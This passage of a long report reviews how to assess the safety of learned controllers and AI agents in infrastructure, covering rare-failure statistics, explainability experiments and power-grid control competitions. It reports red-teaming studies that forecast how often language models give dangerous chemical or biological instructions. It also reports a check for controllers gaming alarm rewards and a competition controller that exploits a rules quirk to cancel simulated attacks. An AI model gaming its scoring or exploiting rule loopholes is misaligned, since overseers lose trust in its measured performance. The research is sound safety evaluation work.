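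Zhao and colleagues use a similar calculation for updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The new version still needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old version drove. It can need more because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's design but has only a weaker belief about how the new one compares. Moving the same car to a new city has the same effect.

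A company can also demonstrate safety in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which the size of each stage of a rollout depends on a cautious estimate of the chance that the next period of operation will be free of failures. A small fleet does less harm if the estimate is wrong, and its safe operation provides evidence for expanding it. This works well for faults that affect cars one at a time, but a fault that appears only in a blackout may stay hidden until the fleet is large.

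Proofs can reduce the amount of testing more. Suppose engineers have proved that a program is safe on all inputs except a group that turns up in a fraction *w* of real use. Ray and Thakkar calculate that the engineers then need to test only within that group, and that 3*w*/τ failure-free runs are enough to show a failure rate below τ. For a target of one in a billion, proving 99.9% of use safe cuts the number of tests from three billion to three million, and proving all but a millionth of use safe cuts it to 3,000.

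Their own tool combines proof and sampling in this way for fairly small programs that do integer arithmetic. On programs with rare, concentrated failures, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. A neural network in a chiller plant is much harder to divide up. The calculation also assumes that people know exactly how often each input occurs. If record heat is ten times as common as the engineers thought, *w* should be ten times larger, and they will have run only a tenth of the tests they needed.

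### Searching for failures

Nearly all random testing covers ordinary conditions. Engineers can learn more per test by deliberately creating difficult conditions, usually in a simulator.

In *fault injection*, engineers break something and watch whether the safeguards cope. They might freeze a temperature sensor at its last reading, cut the link to the cloud or stop a chiller. These tests estimate how often the plant fails once a fault has occurred, but engineers need maintenance records to know how often the fault occurs. If 300 tests with a frozen sensor all end safely, the 3/*n* rule puts the unsafe share below 1%. With ten frozen sensors a year, the plant should have at most about one unsafe outcome per decade from this cause. Engineers can inject many faults into the real plant on a mild day, which avoids simulator error. They need a simulator for the dangerous faults, and if its water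 warms more slowly than the real water, the backup will seem to arrive in time when it would not. Both methods test only the faults that somebody thought to list.

In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement-learning program puts together the sequence of faults by controlling the simulated surroundings, such as the weather, sensor noise and equipment breakdowns. The program is rewarded for making the plant fail and penalized for each unlikely event it uses, so it looks for the most probable route to a failure. Suppose the plant fails if a pump stops, a sensor drifts and the load jumps in the same hour, each with a probability of one in ten, or if a main pipe bursts, with a probability of one in ten thousand. The search should settle on the three small problems, because their combined probability is one in a thousand.

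The search produces an example of a failure and a rough idea of how likely it is. It doesn't give the total failure rate, since there may be many other routes to failure, and a search that finds nothing may just have searched badly. The search also tends to find errors in the simulator. If a bug makes the simulated water boil whenever two valves close at the same time, the program will probably find that first, so an engineer has to check each discovery against a better model or the real plant. It is more dangerous if the simulator can't produce a failure that could happen in the real plant, because no search will find it.

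Engineers can estimate the rate of a rare failure with *importance sampling*, which makes the failure more common in a simulator and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a plant overheats only if both of its chillers trip in the same hour, and each trips with a probability of one in a thousand. If the trips are independent, the plant overheats in one hour in a million, and ordinary simulation would need about a million one-hour runs to see it once. The engineers raise the probability of each trip to one half, so about 250 of every 1,000 runs end in overheating. This makes overheating 250,000 (500 × 500) times too likely, so they count each of those runs as 1/250,000 of a failure. The 250 runs add up to 0.001 failures in 1,000 runs, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a typical error of about 5%.

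That 5% covers only random sampling error. If a dip in the supply voltage trips both chillers together once in 10,000 hours, the true rate is about a hundred times higher than the estimate. Running the simulation a million times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Engineers can also raise the wrong probabilities. If they make chiller trips common but leave pump failures rare, and pump failures are the main danger, they will probably see no pump failures in the simulation and report a rate that is too low.

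Ray and Thakkar also mention *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. Suppose the water reaches 10 °C on one simulated day in a hundred. The engineers save the simulator's state at those moments and start many new runs from there. If one in a hundred of these runs reaches 11 °C, and one in a hundred of the runs started from 11 °C reaches 12 °C, the probability of reaching 12 °C is one in a million. This method takes thousands of runs instead of millions. The estimate depends on the simulator being accurate at every level, including the hottest, where the real plant has supplied the least data.

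Developers can test driverless cars in simulated traffic where neural networks drive the other vehicles. The networks are trained to drive mostly as people would, but to cut in or brake hard when this is most likely to cause a crash. If the software records how much more likely it made each manoeuvre, it can weight the crashes accordingly, as in importance sampling, and estimate a crash rate. Otherwise, the dangerous situations it produces can help developers find faults but can't show how often those situations would happen. The weights also depend on how often real drivers make dangerous manoeuvres, which is hard to estimate because developers have seen so few of them.

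Cheaper computing has made all of these methods more practical. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that it allows very extensive simulated testing, but added that people must then decide whether they can trust the test equipment to work properly and identify failures correctly. Suppose simulations put the failure rate at one in a billion runs, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator leaves out a failure that really happens once in 10,000 runs. The expected failure rate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the simulated rate, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw in the simulator.

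### Forecasting rare AI behaviour

An AI agent that repairs a plant poses a different problem, because it can respond to the same request with different actions. A request that an agent has handled safely ten times may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful command. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures that no test has yet produced. Their evidence comes from language models answering questions, not from infrastructure.

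Jones and colleagues measure the probability *p* that the model's answer to each test query shows some unwanted behaviour. Most values are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that −ln *p* for the worst query among *n* falls roughly as a power of *n*. The researchers fit this curve to the ten worst queries in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

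Let *p* be the probability that a query produces the behaviour. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a −ln *p* below 8, and one in 1,000 has a −ln *p* below 4. The threshold halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 2 for 10,000 queries and 1 for 100,000. The worst query in the test produces the behaviour about 2% of the time, so a tester who samples one answer to it will probably see nothing wrong. The worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour 37% of the time.

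Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on models in Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, using queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely a model was to give such instructions in response to the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast still gives a useful warning to a developer who would otherwise have seen no failures.

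The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, but the requests that reach a plant's agent during a blackout will not look like those from the month before. Jones and colleagues also checked the method only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to work for larger ones, but this is hard to confirm before deployment.

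Measuring very small values of *p* can take thousands of answers to a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to this problem. It steers the model towards harmful answers, so that they become common, and then corrects for the steering. The method samples from variants of the model itself, so it doesn't need a simulator, but it still needs a reliable way to judge which answers are harmful.

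### Consistency

An agent can also fail by getting wrong today what it got right yesterday. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this in 18 models that were current in November 2026. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers.

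The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score, which required consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict score. Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so these are not failure rates for everyday work. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

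The pattern of the errors matters more to an operator than their number. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered only about 70% correctly on all 16 tries. It scored 92.4% because it made nearly all of its errors on the same few questions every time, so asking it again or taking a majority vote of its answers would fix almost nothing. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost score came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

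A tester also could not have found the questions a model would fail by trying similar ones. Among the top 12 models, in most families where a model made any error, it failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. An agent that has restarted three kinds of server without trouble may still fail on a fourth that looks just like them.

Different models often failed on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, though they mostly got the other three right. Littlewood and Strigini described the same pattern in programs written by separate teams. Such shared failures weaken the case for having one language model check another. A person may be a better check, because people and models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of questions. The volunteers did worst on logical deduction,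 which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak.

But people could not have predicted which questions the models would miss by how hard the questions seemed to them. The models correctly answered 89% of the original questions that all four volunteers had solved, and 93% of those that one volunteer had failed. An operator who checks an agent's work only when the task looks hard would miss many of its mistakes.

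## Does explaining a controller's decisions help people predict them?

If operators can't tell from a task's difficulty when software will fail, seeing how it reaches its decisions might help. Engineers can show why the software chose a particular action, replace it with something people can read, or teach people what it has discovered. These methods can make a controller feel more familiar, but operators benefit only if they can then predict its next action or recognise a bad one.

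### Explaining one decision on a grid

TenneT's operators can relieve a congested line by changing the connections inside a substation. For example, they can connect some of the lines to one metal bar and the rest to another, so that the substation behaves like two. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) calls this *bus splitting*.

Suppose a learned controller recommends a split when line A is at 99% of its limit and line B is at 40%. The lines typically run at 70% and 60%, respectively. The controller gives splitting a score of 0 when both lines are at their typical loadings, 4 when only A rises to 99%, 0 when only B falls to 40%, and 10 when both changes happen together.

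*Feature attribution* divides those 10 points between the inputs. If an analyst changes A first, A gets 4 points and B gets 6. If the analyst changes B first, A gets all 10 and B gets none. A common method, the *Shapley value*, averages over the possible orders, which gives A 7 points and B 3. The result also depends on which input values count as typical. At night, when B is usually at 40%, A would get all 10 points for the same decision by the same network. The operator can't tell from either answer what the controller will do if B rises to 50%.

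A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the controller's action. Software searches for such a change and might report that the controller would have left the substation alone if line B had been at 50%. The operator can use this as a forecast and check it later. But B can't rise by ten points while every other line stays the same, because the extra power has to come from somewhere. The explanation would be more useful if the software changed something that can vary independently, such as the output of a wind farm, and recalculated all the flows in a simulator.

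Some counterfactual explanations only repeat rules that engineers wrote. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes a series of grid-control competitions in which an early winner acted only when a line's loading passed a threshold, and every later solution did the same. The paper's own baseline controller uses a threshold of 98%. The explanation that this controller would have done nothing if every line had been below 98% is therefore true regardless of what the controller has learned.

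Neither method shows whether the split would relieve line A. The operator needs a grid simulation for that, like the ones GridOptions provides for its plans.

AI agents can also give their reasons in words. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that power-system operators need to understand the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation, and describes agents that display their plans, tool calls and solver outputs. An operator can check a solver's output by running the solver again. The agent's written explanation is harder to check, because it comes from the same model as the recommendation and may not describe what determined it.

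### What happens when people see the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can make use of a fully visible model. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its result. They guessed each prediction before seeing it.

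In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula forecast the model's output much better than the other groups did. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw the eight-input formula made the worst forecasts, worse even than people who saw no formula.

But better forecasts did not lead to better decisions. People with the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input one, though copying it would have made them more accurate on typical apartments. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. For the more unusual one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3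 in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Both changes would be easy to try in a control room.

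This evidence doesn't come from infrastructure, so it is hard to say whether operators would do better or worse. They might do better because they know their plant far better than most people know the apartment market. But the formula was short and exactly true, whereas an attribution for a neural network leaves out most of what the network does.

Studies with professionals are starting to appear, but they have measured less. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct aircraft in a simulated sector. A display marked the other aircraft that each program treated as relevant. The controllers noticed that Hawk was treating it as a problem that a faster aircraft was catching up with a slower one at only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". They had found a fault and its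 likely cause, as an explanation should allow. But the study recorded only their comments and did not measure how much the display improved their forecasts.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool that lets controllers replay each conflict between aircraft, the strategy the software chose and the changes it made. Its designers intend it for training and validation because they think so much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine work. Their view is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it fits what happened with the eight-input formula.

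Explanations may work better when they target a known kind of error. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in parole decisions, another task outside infrastructure. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control the bias, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real systems. Plant operators usually don't know in advance which error to look for.

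*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares four styles of explanation for cybersecurity alerts, measuring both people's accuracy and how often they change their first judgement after reading an explanation. Both measures are necessary because a persuasive explanation can lead someone to abandon a correct answer. A plant could run a similar test on recorded decisions. Operators would write down what they expected the controller to do, then mark the actions they thought were mistakes. Half the operators would have explanations and half would not. The plant should score the two tasks separately, because in the apartment experiments the people who forecast best were not the best at catching errors.

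### Copying a network into a decision tree

Engineers can also replace the network with a simpler model. In *distillation*, they record the actions the network chooses in many situations and train the simpler model to imitate them. This model is often a *decision tree*, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether line A is above 95%. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) applies this method to software that assigns jobs to a computing cluster. It notes that trees trained directly by reinforcement learning struggled even to balance a pole on a cart, a standard beginner's problem, and that trees copied from a network perform better.

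The copy's loss of accuracy depends on the shape of the network's decisions. Suppose a network splits a substation whenever the loadings of two lines add up to more than 100%, and each loading is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The tree tests one line at a time, so it approximates this sloping boundary with steps. With *n* steps, it needs about 2*n* final branches and differs from the network in 1/(4*n*) of cases. It can match the network in 99% of cases with about 50 final branches, but 99.9% requires about 500, and few operators would read that many.

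A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a tree that agrees with the network 99% of the time will differ from it about three times a day. Each difference may take the plant to a state the network never reached, which the tree's training examples don't cover. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the tree in a simulator, recording what the network would have done in the new states, and retraining the tree on those records. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) also patches the tree for edge cases, which is much easier than patching a network because an engineer can find the branch responsible.

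If the tree controls the plant, an operator can read the controller's rules directly. If the network still controls the plant and the tree only summarises it, forecasts based on the tree will be wrong wherever the two differ. They are most likely to differ in rare conditions, for which there were the fewest examples.

### Google's scheduling rule

Code can be much more compact than a decision tree. The substation rule "split if A plus B exceeds 100%" fits in one line of code, but a tree would need hundreds of branches to copy it closely. Google uses a short piece of code to help assign work across its data centres.

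The code came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the better programs become material for the next round. An early version worked on Borg, the software that places computing jobs on Google's machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are free, it can't take more jobs and the processors sit idle. The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the seven-line function that the system found for choosing a machine. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory, then

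score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 16 cores and 20 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.25, *m* is 0.8 and the score is about −4.6. The job goes to the first machine. Placing it on the second would have left 12 cores and only 4 gigabytes free.

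An engineer can predict a good deal from this formula, such as that when two machines are equally balanced, the one with more room will be chosen. But the formula doesn't explain why that choice suits Google's workloads. Google established that it does by testing the rule in a simulator, first on past workloads and then on recent ones that the search had not used, and by measuring the results after deployment. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, reports that the rule had been in use for over a year by then.

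Google chose the rule over a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The technical paper doesn't report how much better it performed. Google also had an easier problem than most plants do. The rule has only four inputs, and it ranks only machines that Borg has already determined can run the job. A bad choice therefore wastes capacity but can't put a job on a machine that can't run it.

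People can also use a design they can inspect but find strange. In Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips.

### Readable code with hidden failures

Readable code may still fail in ways nobody has noticed. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for deciding which computing requests to admit to a batch with limited capacity, then tested the rules on recorded streams of requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Rules written to get the best average result beat first come, first served by about 30% on average but did worse than it on 7.5% of the streams. Over the worst 5% of streams, the loss averaged about 9% of what first come, first served normally achieves.

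The rules failed on short streams because they rejected low-value requests to wait for better ones, and the streams ended before those arrived. Reading the code helped Karimi and colleagues explain these failures, but they needed the tests to learn how often the strategy failed and how much value was lost.

They fixed the problem by giving the language model a different objective. For each stream, they subtracted the old rule's cost from the new rule's, then averaged the worst 5% of these differences. If that average is below zero, the new rule must also be better overall. Rules written to minimise this number improved the average result by only 12%, but did worse than first come, first served on fewer than one stream in 10,000.

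Karimi and colleagues then check the finished rule on new data and calculate a statistical upper bound on the same number. Across seven problems, they certified an improvement with 99% confidence in 24 of 35 attempts. The certificate doesn't require understanding the code and would work equally well for a neural network, but it covers only workloads like those in the test.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

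A network may also contain knowledge that people could use. The most careful attempt to extract it comes from chess, not infrastructure. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked.

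When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and prefers one. Its network turns each position along the way into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues look for a second list, *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(inferior)

at each step of the preferred continuation and the inferior ones. They treat *v* as a possible concept, something that AlphaZero's plan increases. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to improve, and if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

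Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. No one explained the concepts to them in words. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, though one solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

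A correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play, so the score also measures how well people could predict the program. After studying examples, some of the best players in the world still missed about half of its moves on these difficult positions. The improvement is uncertain because the sample was tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves.

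The data-centre operators who picked up new practices from Google's cooling recommendations may also have learned from examples. A plant could turn its controller's recorded decisions into training puzzles. But a new chiller or a retrained network could make earlier lessons wrong, whereas the rules of chess stay the same.

### Whether to insist on readable controllers

Some people argue that nobody should use an opaque model where a readable one performs as well, because the opaque one is harder to debug and predict. Google's scheduling rule is a good example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones, and Zetto and colleagues note that rule-based expert systems repeatedly finished in the top three of the grid competitions.

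Engineers can sometimes simplify a controller with little loss of performance, even if they keep the network. Zetto and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated grid with 14 substations, where a perfect run lasted 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. It kept the grid running for an average of 7,340 steps with only the line loadings as inputs, compared with 7,287 with all the available data, and it learned faster. Fewer inputs would also give an operator less to keep track of.

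Others reply that tested performance matters more than explanation. In the same simulations, Zetto's best controller, which searches through possible future actions before choosing one, lasted for 98.4% of the four weeks, against 91.8% for the best alternative that reacts without searching. An operator might reasonably accept a less familiar controller for that gain. But both controllers used neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance an operator would lose by choosing a readable one. The apartment and Azure experiments support this view more directly, because people overlooked a flaw in a formula they could see, and only testing showed how often the readable code failed.

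The disagreement matters most in conditions the tests don't cover. An engineer with an afternoon to study the apartment formula would probably notice that a second bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment can't be worth $350,000, even if no such apartment had appeared in the test data. Most participants had to judge it in passing, as an operator would during a shift. Readable controllers are therefore likely to help designers and accident investigators more than the person on duty. That is still a good reason to choose a readable controller over a network that performs about as well, provided engineers test it just as thoroughly.

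## Can a controller warn its operators before it fails?

Operators on shift rarely have time to study how a controller works. Even an operator who understands nothing about it could use a warning that it is about to fail, as long as the warning comes early enough to act on and isn't one of dozens that day. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether software can give such warnings comes from a 2021 competition on a simulated power grid.

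### A competition that scored warnings

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has organised a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which teams submit software to operate a simulated grid. Entries had improved each year, but in slides about the project Marot (2022) calls them still far from near-perfect and says that operators would not trust them to run alone. RTE therefore held an edition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), that asked for controllers that could also tell an operator when they were in trouble. Later controllers perform better, but Marot and colleagues published the time of each failure of the two best entries and the time of the best alarm before it, so anyone can check the warnings one by one.

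The grid had 36 substations. Every five minutes, a controller could change the connections inside a substation, switch a line in or out, or adjust the power stations' output. If a line stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically and its current moved to other lines, which could then overload. The run ended as soon as any customer lost power.

A separate program, the *opponent*, attacked the grid by disconnecting lines. It picked one line at a time from a list of ten, favouring those that carried the heaviest loads, and kept it out for two to eight hours. The attacks came at random times, about once a day on average, and represented natural faults as well as sabotage. Controllers could simulate the immediate effect of an action before taking it, but they could not find out when the next attack would come.

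Each controller ran the grid through 24 scenarios, each lasting a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps. It could send an alarm at any step, subject to an *attention budget* that represented the operator's limited attention. If α is the attention left, then

α(next step) = α − 1 after an alarm

α(next step) = α + 1.5/288 otherwise, up to a maximum of 3

A day has 288 steps, so a day without alarms restores 1.5 units. A controller needs at least one unit to send an alarm. With a full budget, it can send three in a row, but then it has to wait 16 hours to send another. It can send at most 13 in a week.

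An alarm counted as useful if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the collapse, ideally 35. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator with less than 10 minutes could not study the problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead was not selective enough. The alarm also had to name one of three regions of the grid. A controller earned 100 points for surviving the week and up to 100 for a useful alarm before a failure, but lost 200 if it failed without one. These points made up 30% of its total score, and the rest came from the cost of running the grid.

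### What the best two controllers achieved

The two best controllers each survived 16 of the 24 weeks, and both failed in seven of the same scenarios. The winner sent a useful alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four.

Both controllers also sent alarms before the other seven failures, but at the wrong time. Six came only 10 minutes before the collapse, too late to earn any points, and one came too early, 75 minutes before. The late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line, after which the controller could not keep the grid running long enough for its alarm to count. By then an operator would probably have seen the problem on the ordinary displays.

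The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78. Each kept the grid running for about 130 simulated days, so they sent roughly 80 and 105 alarms in total, or about 17 and 26 for each failure they gave useful warning of. The other alarms weren't necessarily mistakes, since some may have marked a real danger that the controller then removed, but an operator would have had to look into all of them.

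The winner did better partly because it looked further ahead. It used a neural network to search through sequences of up to four actions, simulated the best ones, and sent an alarm only if none would relieve the overload. The runner-up didn't plan ahead this way and reacted quickly to any overload. It also had a trained model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, but this added only a few points to its score. Its attention budget was too low to send an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one January scenario, the runner-up used up its budget 75 minutes before it failed. The winner survived almost to the end of the same week and sent a warning 20 minutes before it failed.

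Some of the good timing may have been luck. In two scenarios, both controllers sent their last alarm at about the right moment, but Marot and colleagues note that the controllers had used up their attention budget and would probably have sent another alarm if they could. The researchers also checked whether any controller had deliberately let the grid collapse after an alarm to earn points, and found no sign of it.

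The alarms were much worse at showing where the trouble was. According to the published formula, an alarm *d* minutes before the collapse earns

100 × (1 − |35 − *d*|/25) × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the alarm names the right region and 0.67 if it doesn't. The published scores don't fit this formula. An alarm 40 minutes ahead should earn either 80 or 54 points, but both alarms with that timing received 64. All nine useful alarms do fit a quadratic version,

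100 × (1 − ((35 − *d*)/25)²) × *F*

with *F* equal to 1 or two-thirds. At 40 minutes this gives 96 points for the right region and 64 otherwise. A general scoring rule in the simulator's software, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, also uses a quadratic, and gives no bonus to an alarm that names more than one region.

If the competition used this version, only one of the nine useful alarms named the right region and no other. A random choice among the three regions would have been right about three times in nine. Marot and colleagues conclude that the controllers were not selective enough about the area of failure, though they don't give this count. An operator who trusted the alarm would usually have spent part of the 35 minutes looking in the wrong place.

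The attention formula stood in for the operator, so no person received an alarm, studied the grid or tried to save it. The results therefore don't show that a useful alarm would have prevented a blackout. In the formula, a needless alarm uses one unit of attention, the same as a correct one, whereas a person who has looked into 16 alarms for nothing may ignore the next. Operators in real control rooms also receive alarms from other equipment. The competition measured how well software can forecast its own failure with a limit on how often it can raise an alarm, which is necessary for a useful warning but not enough for one.

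### A better controller may fail with less warning

Marot and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment that may matter more than the competition itself. They wrote a simple rule that sends an alarm if one line is out of service and another is overloaded. They attached it to two controllers, one that never did anything and a capable one that relied heavily on simulation, and ran both on the same 24 scenarios, each now a month long. Both controllers eventually failed in all 24. The rule gave a useful alarm before 14 of the do-nothing controller's failures, but only 10 of the capable one's.

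If nobody acts, an overload while a power line is already out will almost certainly collapse the grid, so an alarm at that point is nearly always right. A capable controller often fixes the overload, and the alarm then wastes the operators' attention. The failures it doesn't prevent tend to have more complicated causes or to happen suddenly after an attack.

The second version of the rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, and sent an alarm if a loss would cause a serious overload. This raised the number of useful alarms from 14 to 21 out of 24 for the controller that did nothing, but only from 10 to 13 for the capable one. With so few scenarios, the earlier gap between the controllers could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 21 and 13 is harder to attribute to chance.

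Here is an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose a grid meets 100 dangerous situations. In 80 slow ones, a line overloads well before the grid collapses, and in 20 sudden ones, the grid collapses within minutes of losing a line. A controller that does nothing fails in all 100, and an overload alarm gives useful warning of 80 of these failures. A better controller resolves 72 of the slow situations and 4 of the sudden ones. It fails only 24 times, but the alarm gives useful warning of only 8 of these failures, or a third. The alarm still sounds in all 80 slow situations, and 72 of these alarms are now needless.

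The better controller is still much safer, but its operator gets less warning of each failure and has more reason to distrust the alarm. This pattern need not always hold, because different controllers may need different alarm rules. The experiment tested only two hand-written rules, and Marot and colleagues expected that a trained alarm could do better.

*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) collected about 40,000 failures of three controllers on a simulated grid with 118 substations and sorted them into five types. It then trained models to recognise the state of the grid 25, 15 or 5 minutes before a failure. The models predicted whether a failure was imminent with 87% accuracy.

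The accuracy figure does not account for how rarely a good controller fails. An alarm that checks the grid every five minutes and is wrong 13% of the time in safe conditions would send about 37 false alarms a day, whereas the 2021 attention budget allowed an average of 1.5. Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would then miss more failures. Warnings given five minutes before a failure would also have been too late to count in the 2021 competition.

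### Warning about the next line to fail

In 2023, RTE changed what it asked controllers to predict. An alarm about a collapse depends partly on luck, because nobody can forecast a random attack. A controller can more reasonably forecast whether it would cope if a particular line failed in the next hour, so RTE asked it to send an *alert* when it expected not to cope. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the company that says it finished first in the competition, points out that a poor controller would send many alerts and a perfect one none.

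The simulator's general scoring rule for alerts shows how such a system trades one kind of error against the other. By default, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* judges each attack by whether the grid survives the next hour:

| | Grid survives | Grid collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent before the attack | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

Let *p* be the probability that the attack would cause a collapse. The controller's average score is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) if it sends an alert and (1 − *p*) − 10*p* if it stays silent. These simplify to 3*p* − 1 and 1 − 11*p*, so the alert is the better choice when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. A controller that follows this rule perfectly will often send alerts about attacks it would have survived. Reducing needless alerts requires a lower penalty for an unannounced collapse, and that choice depends on how much damage a blackout would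 do and how busy the operators are.

RTE (2023) gave alerts 25% of the total score in that year's competition, grid operation 60% and renewable energy use 15%. The top three entries scored 61, 49 and 47 for their alerts. Artelys came first because of its alerts, since the second entry ran the grid slightly better and used more renewable energy. These scores can't be compared with those from 2021, because the grid and the rules were different, and we can't tell from them how many failures the alerts caught.

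The latest results come from a 2026 benchmark that the research project AI4REALNET lists in *AI Competitions*. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports that its controller completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios on the 118-substation grid. The controller, which isn't learned, generates candidate actions by optimisation and simulates each one ten minutes ahead.

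Part of this success comes from a quirk in the rules. The simulated opponent cancels an attack on a region if any line it could target there is already disconnected, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. In 764 practice scenarios, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. But the controller still completed 679 of those scenarios without the trick, compared with 706 with it. A controller that did nothing completed 152.

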